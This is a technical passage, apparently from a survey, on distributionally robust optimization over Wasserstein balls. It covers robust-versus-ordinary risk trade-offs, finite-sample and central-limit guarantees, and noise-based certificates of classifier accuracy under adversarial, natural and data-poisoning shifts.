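Suppose $y=x^\top\theta_0$ plus noise of variance 1, where $\theta_0$ has length 1 and the inputs are uncorrelated with mean zero and variance 1, and let $\varepsilon=0.5$. If the model uses the weights $t\theta_0$, its ordinary risk is $1+(1-t)^2$, and the formula gives the robust risk.

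| Weights | Ordinary risk | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|
| $\theta_0$ | 1.00 | 2.25 |
| $0.85\,\theta_0$ | 1.02 | 2.06 |
| $0.70\,\theta_0$ | 1.09 | 1.94 |
| $0.42\,\theta_0$ | 1.33 | 1.87 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The true weights $\theta_0$ give the lowest ordinary risk, and shrinking them to 42% gives the lowest robust risk. Between these two, no linear model can lower one risk without raising the other. Shrinking the weights to 70% achieves four fifths of the possible reduction in robust risk, with about a quarter of the rise in ordinary risk that shrinking to 42% causes. Shrinking them below 42% raises both risks. At radii above 0.71, the most robust linear model has zero weights, so it ignores the input.

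For classification, the trade-off between standard and adversarial risk depends on how the adversary measures distance. Mehrabi and colleagues consider two Gaussian classes centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and linear classifiers under zero-one loss. If the features are uncorrelated with equal variance and distance is Euclidean, the classifier with weights $\mu$ minimizes both risks, so there is no trade-off.

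The trade-off returns when we measure distance by the largest change to any feature. Let $\mu=(1,0.2)$, with variance 1 in each feature. The best ordinary classifier uses both features and has an error of 15.4%, while one that uses only the first feature has an error of 15.9%. But the adversary can change both features at once, and changes to the second feature don't affect the one-feature classifier. Over a $W_2$ ball of radius 0.1, the one-feature classifier has a worst-case error of 29.3%, compared with 30.3% for the two-feature classifier. These worst-case errors come from applying the greedy attack to the Gaussian distances.

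Mehrabi and colleagues find the general curves for classification by minimizing weighted sums of the two risks, because they take zero-one loss to be convex in the model's weights. Zero-one loss is not convex, so this method may miss some of the best compromises. The Euclidean case doesn't depend on that step.

They also fitted a two-layer network with random, fixed first-layer weights to a random quadratic function of ten variables. Increasing the network's width from 250 to 1,000 units lowered both risks but did not shorten the trade-off curve. They computed the robust risk from its first-order expansion, so the result applies only to small radii.

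## Guarantees from finite samples and certificates under shifted data

The worst-case loss over a ball around a dataset is computed from that dataset, and a classifier's loss in use can differ from it for two reasons. The dataset is only a sample from $P$, and an attack or a change in the world may since have turned $P$ into another distribution. A Wasserstein ball can account for either difference, but the two require different radii. Birrell and Shen point out that a radius meant to prevent overfitting should shrink to zero as the sample size $n$ grows, while a radius for adversarial training should stay fixed, since collecting more data doesn't weaken an attacker.

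In principle, one ball can cover both sampling error and an attack. If $P$ lies within $\varepsilon_1$ of the sample and the attack moves $P$ by at most $\varepsilon_2$, the attacked distribution lies within $\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2$ of the sample. The problem is that $\varepsilon_1$ can be large.

### Why covering the true distribution takes so much data

If $P$ is uniform on the $d$-dimensional unit cube, the $W_1$ distance between $P$ and the sample is at least the average distance from a random point to its nearest sample point, because all the mass has to move to one of the $n$ sample points. Balls of radius $r$ around the sample points have total volume proportional to $nr^d$, so they can't cover most of the cube until $r$ is of order $n^{-1/d}$. The average distance, and therefore $W_1$, is at least of this order.

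A radius of that order also suffices when $d > 2$, and Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn based their finite-sample guarantee on this fact. If the ball contains $P$, the largest average loss over the ball is at least the average loss under $P$, for any loss function.

This rate is too slow to be useful for images. With $d=3{,}072$, a hundred times as much data reduces the radius by only 0.15%. Photographs fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, so their effective dimension is lower, but even in 20 dimensions, halving the radius takes about a million times as much data.

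If points with different labels are infinitely far apart, the distance between $P$ and the sample is infinite unless their class proportions match exactly, and no ball around the sample contains $P$. An exact match is unlikely. If two classes are equally common under $P$, a random sample of 10,000 contains exactly 5,000 of each with a probability of only 0.8%. A ball meant to contain $P$ therefore needs a finite distance between labels.

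### Rates near $n^{-1/2}$

A guarantee can hold even if the ball doesn't contain $P$. The distance $W_1$ compares the averages of every function that changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, but the guarantee only needs to cover the losses of the models the learner might choose.

For a linear loss $\theta^\top z$, a Wasserstein ball around the sample can bound the true average loss even when it is far too small to contain the true distribution $P$. Suppose $z$ has 100 independent standard normal coordinates and $n=10{,}000$. The largest average loss within a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ is the sample average plus $\varepsilon\|\theta\|$. The true average exceeds the sample average by at most $\|\theta\|$ times the distance between the true mean and the sample mean. That distance is about $\sqrt{100/10{,}000}=0.1$ and is below 0.12 with 99% probability. With that probability, a ball of radius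 0.12 gives an upper bound on the true loss for every $\theta$ at once. But a new point is typically about 11 away from the nearest sample point, so a ball that contains $P$ would need a radius about 90 times as large.

Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, extends this to general losses for orders between 1 and 2. With a radius of order $n^{-1/2}$, up to logarithmic factors, the following holds with high probability for all models in the class at once:

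$$\text{true average loss}\;\le\;\text{worst average loss in the ball around the sample}\;+\;\text{a remainder of order }1/n.$$

Taking the worst case over the Wasserstein ball raises the average loss by roughly the radius times the steepest slope of the loss at order 1, or times its root mean square gradient at order 2. Under Gao's conditions, the same quantity bounds how far a sample average can be from the true average, so one radius works for both flat and steep losses. Earlier work by Blanchet and colleagues also gave a radius of order $n^{-1/2}$, but only in the limit of large $n$ with the dimension fixed.

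Gao's conditions on $P$ have to exclude cases where a $W_2$ ball of radius $n^{-1/2}$ is far too small to cover the sampling error. Suppose, for example, that the data form two equally common clusters a distance of 1 apart, and a smooth loss is 0 throughout one cluster and 1 throughout the other. The gradient is zero at every data point. With 10,000 examples, the share of the sample in each cluster typically differs from one half by about 0.005, and the average loss is off by the same amount. But a ball of radius $n^{-1/2}=0.01$ limits the mean squared distance moved to 0.0001, so the adversary can move only about 0.0001 of the mass from one cluster to the other, which changes the average loss by much less than the sampling error.

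Le and Malick prove a bound that has no remainder term and also covers this kind of data. They assume a compact input space and a compact class of continuous losses that is not too complex, which includes ReLU networks. Their radius is also of order $n^{-1/2}$, but it limits the average transport cost, so when the cost is the $p$-th power of the distance, the $W_p$ radius is of order $n^{-1/(2p)}$, or $n^{-1/4}$ for $p=2$. In the example with two clusters, a $W_2$ radius of $n^{-1/4}=0.1$ lets the adversary move 0.01 of the mass across, enough to cover the typical error of 0.005.

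The larger radius makes the bound looser. For losses that change by at most $L$ per unit of distance, Le and Malick show that the robust risk on the sample exceeds the true average loss by at most a constant times $n^{-1/(2p)}$ when the radius has its smallest permitted order. When $p = 2$, reducing this limit on the excess tenfold takes 10,000 times as much data.

The constants are large too. The theorem applies only if

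$$n>\frac{16(\alpha+\beta)^2}{\rho_{\mathrm{crit}}^2},$$

where $\rho_{\mathrm{crit}}$ is the critical radius for the class of losses, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the size of the losses, the complexity of the class and a lower bound on the optimal multiplier. If all of these quantities, including the critical radius, equal 1, the theorem requires about 2.6 million examples for 95% confidence. The complexity term grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so a large network would need far more. Le and Malick have removed the input dimension from the rate, but their theorem doesn't supply a usable radius for an image classifier. In practice, as Gao notes, people often choose the radius by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that does best on data left out of training. A radius chosen this way may work well, but it comes without a guarantee.

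### Certifying a fixed radius

When the radius represents an attack, it can stay fixed, and statistics has to deal only with the difference between two averages. Sinha and colleagues derive their certificate this way. For any multiplier $\lambda\ge0$, the easy half of the duality theorem bounds the worst-case loss around $P$. With a transport budget $B$ and cost $c$,

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_c(P,Q)\le B}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;\le\;\lambda B+\mathbb{E}_P[\phi_\lambda],\qquad \phi_\lambda(x,y)=\sup_{x'}\{\ell(x',y)-\lambda c(x,x')\}.$$

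Nobody can average over $P$, so they average $\phi_\lambda$ over the sample and add an error term $e_n$. With probability at least $1-e^{-t}$, the result holds for all networks in the class, all budgets and all multipliers at once. If the network has $k$ parameters and the loss changes at a bounded rate as they change, then

$$e_n=b_1\sqrt{\frac{kA}{n}}+b_2A\sqrt{\frac tn},$$

where $b_1$ and $b_2$ are numerical constants and $A$ combines the size of the loss with how much it can vary across the parameter set.

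Apart from $e_n$, the certificate is tightest at the budget the adversary uses on the sample at the chosen $\lambda$. In the experiments, it came close to the measured worst-case loss near that budget, but Sinha and colleagues left $e_n$ out of those plots. They acknowledge that the full bounds may be too large for security-critical applications because the bounds depend on the number of parameters and the complexity of the class. For a network with a million parameters and 50,000 training images, $\sqrt{k/n}$ is about 4.5. If $b_1$ and $A$ are 1 and the loss is bounded by 1, the error term alone exceeds the largest possible loss.

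The certificate depends on the number of parameters because it covers every network in the class, including the one that training selected. Sinha and colleagues suggest computing $\lambda B$ plus the average of $\phi_\lambda$ on test examples, which bounds the worst-case loss around that test set. A standard inequality extends the bound to $P$. For one trained network, a multiplier fixed in advance and a loss between 0 and 1, an average over 10,000 fresh test images is at most 0.019 too low with 99.9% confidence. Sampling error is therefore a small problem for a single trained network. Finding the maximum in $\phi_\lambda$ is the larger problem, as it is in training.

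Adding noise can make the loss smooth enough for such a search. Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers*, average a loss between 0 and $M$ over Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. They prove that the gradient of the averaged loss changes by at most $2M/\sigma^2$ per unit of distance, even for a ReLU network. With squared Euclidean cost, any multiplier above $M/\sigma^2$ then makes the inner problem concave. They also prove that smoothing never raises the worst-case loss, but this follows from their definition, which requires the distribution to lie in the ball after the noise is added. The maximum is therefore over fewer distributions than before.

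For losses between 0 and $\beta$, Birrell and Shen compare the lowest robust risk that training can achieve on the sample with the lowest one achievable on $P$, at the same fixed radius. The probability that the first exceeds the second by $2D_n+\delta$ or more is at most $e^{-2n\delta^2/\beta^2}$, and the same bound holds for the probability that the second exceeds the first by that much. With $\beta=1$, $n=50{,}000$ and $\delta=0.01$, each probability is below 0.005%. Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from $D_n$, which measures the complexity of the class and tends to zero under suitable assumptions.

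### A pointwise attack inside a Wasserstein ball

Adversarially trained models often fit their training data much better than new data, a problem known as robust overfitting. Selvi, Kreačić and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls*, address it by using a $W_1$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$ to account for sampling error and a separate pointwise limit $a$ to account for the attack. The adversary first picks a distribution in the ball and then moves each input drawn from it by up to $a$.

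Logistic regression makes this tractable. The model has weights $\theta$ and loss $\log(1+e^{-y\theta^\top x})$, with $y=\pm1$. The worst attack lowers $y\theta^\top x$ by $a\|\theta\|_*$, so the loss under attack is

$$\ell_a(x,y)=\log\big(1+e^{-y\theta^\top x+a\|\theta\|_*}\big).$$

This is again a convex loss with a bounded slope, and the earlier duality theory applies to it. If changing a label costs $\kappa$, training amounts to minimizing

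$$\lambda\varepsilon+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max\big\{\ell_a(x_i,y_i),\;\ell_a(x_i,-y_i)-\lambda\kappa\big\}$$

over $\theta$ and $\lambda$, where $\lambda$ must be at least as large as the steepest slope of the loss. At such a price the adversary gains nothing by moving inputs, and only changes of label can still pay.

Selvi and colleagues argue against raising the pointwise limit to cover sampling error, because a pointwise adversary can't change labels and a $W_\infty$ ball has to be very large before it gives a useful guarantee about the true distribution.

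They also use auxiliary data, such as synthetic examples or data from a related source. The true distribution should lie near both the training sample and the auxiliary sample, so they let the adversary choose only from the overlap of two balls. The overlap is smaller than either ball, which makes the model less conservative. Optimizing over it exactly is NP-hard even with one point in each sample, so they solve a conservative convex approximation.

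To contain the true distribution, the ball around the auxiliary data needs a radius at least as large as the distance between the two sources, plus an allowance for sampling error. With unlimited training data, the ball around the training data would shrink to the true distribution, and the auxiliary data would no longer help.

The table gives error rates on new data under attack. The first row averages the published results for ten small tabular datasets. The other rows are for models that distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, trained on 1,000 MNIST images with another 1,000 images by different writers as auxiliary data.

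| Task and attack | Ordinary | Attack only | Attack, auxiliary data mixed in | Attack and one ball | Attack and two balls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten datasets, Euclidean 0.05 | 23.2% | 21.7% | 19.3% | 17.8% | 16.3% |
| Digits, no attack | 1.55% | 1.55% | 1.19% | 0.64% | 0.53% |
| Digits, Euclidean 128/255 | 99.93% | 3.36% | 2.54% | 2.40% | 2.12% |
| Digits, largest pixel change 8/255 | 100.00% | 2.60% | 2.38% | 2.20% | 1.95% |

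Adding one ball without using the auxiliary data helped more than mixing that data in. The two-ball method had the lowest error on every dataset. But Selvi and colleagues chose the radii by cross-validation, so these results don't test the theory of how large the balls must be. When the distance assigned to changing a label is very large, the single ball reduces to a penalty of $\varepsilon$ times the size of the weights. The comparison omits an ordinary weight penalty, which might have achieved part of the gain. The experiments also assume that the defender knows the type and strength of the attack.

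### Central limit theorems for adversarial training

A concentration bound limits how far an estimate can be off, while a central limit theorem gives the shape of its error, from which one can compute a confidence interval. In September 2026, Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, proved two such theorems for the lowest risk that any classifier can achieve against a penalized adversary:

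$$V(P)=\inf_f\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\sup_{x'}\big\{1-f_y(x')-c(x,x')\big\}\Big].$$

Here $f_y(x')$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the label $y$, and $c$ is a smooth cost such as $(\|x-x'\|/\varepsilon)^p$ with $p>1$. Let $V_n$ be the same quantity for a sample. Their first theorem is

$$\sqrt n\,\big(V_n-\mathbb{E}[V_n]\big)\;\to\;N\big(0,\ \mathrm{Var}_P[g(x,y)]\big),$$

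where $g$ is the solution of the dual transport problem and acts as the contribution of each labelled input to the risk. If $g$ has a standard deviation of 0.3 and $n=10{,}000$, then $V_n$ has a standard error of 0.003.

The interval is centred on the average of $V_n$ over repeated samples, not on $V(P)$. Since $V$ is a minimum of averages, $V_n$ is too low on average, and the theorem doesn't bound this bias. For their second theorem, Kim and Kwon add noise from the same distribution to the sample and to $P$. The interval is then centred on the risk itself, but for the noisy version of $P$.

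Both theorems require $g$ to be unique. Kim and Kwon prove this for two classes that have densities and connected supports, except in a degenerate case where the adversary makes all the data ambiguous. They also have to exclude the hard limit used in standard adversarial training, because the risk can jump under that limit. Their example has three equally common classes at the points $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$. The adversary can move each point a distance of at most 1, measured as the sum of the absolute changes in the two coordinates. It can therefore move all three classes to the origin, where any classifier has to guess, so the lowest possible error is 2/3. If the third class is slightly farther to the left, the adversary can merge only the first two, and the lowest possible error drops to 1/3.

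Kim and Kwon also bound how much worse a classifier trained on the sample is than the best one for $P$. Their bound is proportional to $W_1(P,P_n)$, where $P_n$ is the empirical distribution of the sample, so in $d \ge 3$ dimensions it shrinks only like $n^{-1/d}$. The slow rate reappears because they allow every possible classifier, whereas Gao's paper and Le and Malick's paper restrict the class of losses. If the data lie on a set of lower dimension, that dimension replaces $d$.

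### A certificate from added noise

Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, certify accuracy itself for any network without searching for a worst-case perturbation. The network must classify a randomly perturbed version of each input, in both testing and use. Let $S(x)$ be the distribution of perturbed versions of $x$, and let $h(x,y)$ be the probability that the network classifies a draw from $S(x)$ as $y$.

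The derivation starts with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that have the same label. Where their noise distributions overlap, the network receives the same perturbed inputs equally often and is correct equally often. Its accuracy can differ only on the part that doesn't overlap, which is the total variation distance:

$$|h(x_1,y)-h(x_2,y)|\;\le\;\mathrm{TV}\big(S(x_1),S(x_2)\big)\;\le\;\psi(\|x_1-x_2\|).$$

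Here $\psi$ is an increasing concave function that depends only on the noise. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate, only the direction from $x_1$ to $x_2$ matters. The two bell curves cross halfway between the inputs, which gives

$$\psi(s)=2\Phi\Big(\frac{s}{2\sigma}\Big)-1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function.

Now let $Q$ be any distribution within $W_1$ distance $\varepsilon$ of $P$, and take a transport plan that moves inputs by at most $\varepsilon$ on average. The infinite price on relabelling ensures that each input keeps its label. Averaging the inequality over the plan shows that the two accuracies differ by at most the average of $\psi(\|x_1-x_2\|)$. Since $\psi$ is concave, this average is at most $\psi$ of the average distance. Therefore

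$$\big|\text{accuracy under }P-\text{accuracy under }Q\big|\;\le\;\psi(\varepsilon).$$

With $\sigma=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the largest possible loss of accuracy is $2\Phi(0.1)-1$, or 8.0 percentage points. Other values follow from the same formula.

| $W_1$ radius | $\sigma=0.25$ | $\sigma=0.5$ | $\sigma=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15.9 points | 8.0 points | 4.0 points |
| 0.5 | 68.3 points | 38.3 points | 19.7 points |
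| 1 | 95.4 points | 68.3 points | 38.3 points |

More noise gives a better bound on the loss of accuracy but usually makes the images harder to classify. The noise also removes the steep initial rise in the worst-case error. Without noise, the $W_1$ error of the classifier with uniform distances grows like $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$. With $\sigma=0.5$, the error of any classifier grows by at most 0.8 percentage points for every 0.01 of radius.

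In this certificate, the radius covers only the shift, and an ordinary confidence bound covers sampling error. Kumar and colleagues use 100,000 noisy images and 99.9% confidence, which takes about 25 seconds on one graphics processor. If the measured accuracy is 90%, the lower bound from that many independent draws is about 0.3 percentage points lower. But CIFAR-10 has only 60,000 images, so the draws have to reuse some. With 10,000 distinct test images, a bound on accuracy for new photographs would need an allowance of about 0.9 points for sampling error.

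Certifying that an individual prediction is stable requires many noisy versions of each image. Here one version per image is enough, because the certificate covers only average accuracy.

### Color, hue and brightness

For natural changes, Kumar and colleagues measure distance by the settings of a transformation instead of by pixels. A color shift, for example, has three settings, one per color channel. It multiplies each channel by 2 raised to the power of its setting, then rescales the image so that its brightest value is 1. The distance between two images is the length of the shortest vector of settings that turns one into the other, or infinite if no settings do. The proof also requires two successive shifts to be equivalent to a single shift with their settings added together, which they verify for each transformation.

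Suppose a camera fault doubles the red values in a tenth of all photographs. Each affected image moves a distance of at most 1, so the $W_1$ distance is at most 0.1. If the classifier adds Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.5$ to the color settings, it loses at most 8.0 points of accuracy. The same fault can move an image much farther in pixel space. For example, raising the red value of 1,024 pixels from 0.25 to 0.5, with the other channels unchanged, moves the image a Euclidean distance of 8.

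They tested a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10.

| Change | Noise added by the classifier | Largest loss of accuracy at radius $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| Color | Gaussian, in the three color settings | $2\Phi(\varepsilon/2\sigma)-1$ |
| Color | One channel chosen at random | None; certified accuracy 87.1% at every radius |
| Brightness and saturation | Uniform on $[0,b]$ for each setting | $\min\{\varepsilon/b,1\}$ |
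| Hue | A random rotation of all hues | None |

The guarantees for hue and for a single channel don't depend on the radius because the noise erases the information that the shift changes. For example, an image and a hue-shifted copy have the same distribution after their hues are randomly rotated. The classifier can then no longer use that information. This matters little for telling frogs from trucks, but it would make a classifier useless for telling a red traffic light from a green one.

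Kumar and colleagues also measured how accurate networks were under random shifts when no noise was added at test time. The certified accuracy was often higher than the measured accuracy of a network trained in the ordinary way. The certified accuracy was also reasonably close to the measured accuracy of a network trained on randomly shifted images when the shifts were small, and almost matched it for hue. Training on shifted images therefore accounts for much of the practical benefit, and adding noise at test time provides a guarantee for the worst shift of the same size.

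### Adversarial shifts and poisoned data

To certify accuracy under adversarial attack, Kumar and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the pixels and measure Euclidean distance. For comparison, they attack an undefended network with a standard search for small perturbations. They keep only the perturbations below a threshold, so the images that need the largest perturbations stay unchanged, as they do under the greedy adversary. The certified accuracy of the noisy classifier was far above the undefended network's accuracy under this attack. This shows that the certificate isn't vacuous, but an adversarially trained network would have been a more demanding comparison.

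The certificate also applies when the training data are altered and the test data are not. Some methods alter published photographs slightly so that networks trained on them fail on unaltered ones, which could protect people's privacy. If the alterations move each image by at most $\varepsilon$, a noisy classifier's accuracy on unaltered images is at least its accuracy on new altered images minus $\psi(\varepsilon)$. Its accuracy can therefore be low on unaltered images and high on new altered ones only if the alterations are large.

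The proof requires each alteration to be independent of the others, so Kumar and colleagues used a fixed network to design the alterations in one test. These alterations still worked against ordinary training. The noisy classifier had similar accuracy on altered and unaltered images, even when the alterations were large, but its accuracy on both was substantially lower than normal.

### What this means for natural shift

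The certificate covers every distribution in the ball, including ones that arise naturally. Applying it to a real change, such as a new hospital or a new season, requires showing that the change is small in the chosen distance.

Pixel distance often fails this test for harmless changes. Brightening every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1 moves it a Euclidean distance of 5.5. With $\sigma=0.5$, the certified lower bound on accuracy is then zero, even though people would hardly notice the change. Distances based on transformations handle brightness well, but they can be infinite for other small changes. A pure color shift has a small distance, but adding a trace of sensor noise generally makes the distance infinite, because no color setting produces the noisy image. A new camera usually changes color, sharpness and noise together. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that distances fixed in advance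 may not suit more complex perceptual changes, and they leave cases such as weather and facial expressions to future work.

Because the certificate uses a distance that is infinite between examples with different labels, it doesn't cover changes in how common each class is. It also doesn't apply when the meaning of a label changes, for example because doctors adopt a new definition of a disease.

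Measuring the distance between two collections of photographs is difficult too. When every new image is an altered copy of an old one, the average size of the alterations is an upper bound on $W_1$. Independent collections have no such pairing, so estimates of the distance again converge at the slow rate $n^{-1/d}$. In the example with 100 normal coordinates, two samples of 10,000 from the same distribution are more than 10 apart, although the true distance is zero. Using the distance between samples as the radius would be cautious, because on average it overestimates the distance between the distributions, but for images the resulting guarantee would usually be worthless. Selvi and colleagues note that the distance between two data sources is typically unknown and that the common approach is to choose it by cross-validation. They mention exceptions, such as synthetic data that a privacy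 method generates at a known distance from the original.

A small distance would also not show that training against a ball is the best preparation for natural shift. In experiments by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, ordinary training did better on both newer sets of photographs. A bound on the worst distribution in a ball can hold for networks trained either way without predicting which will do better on the distribution that actually occurs.
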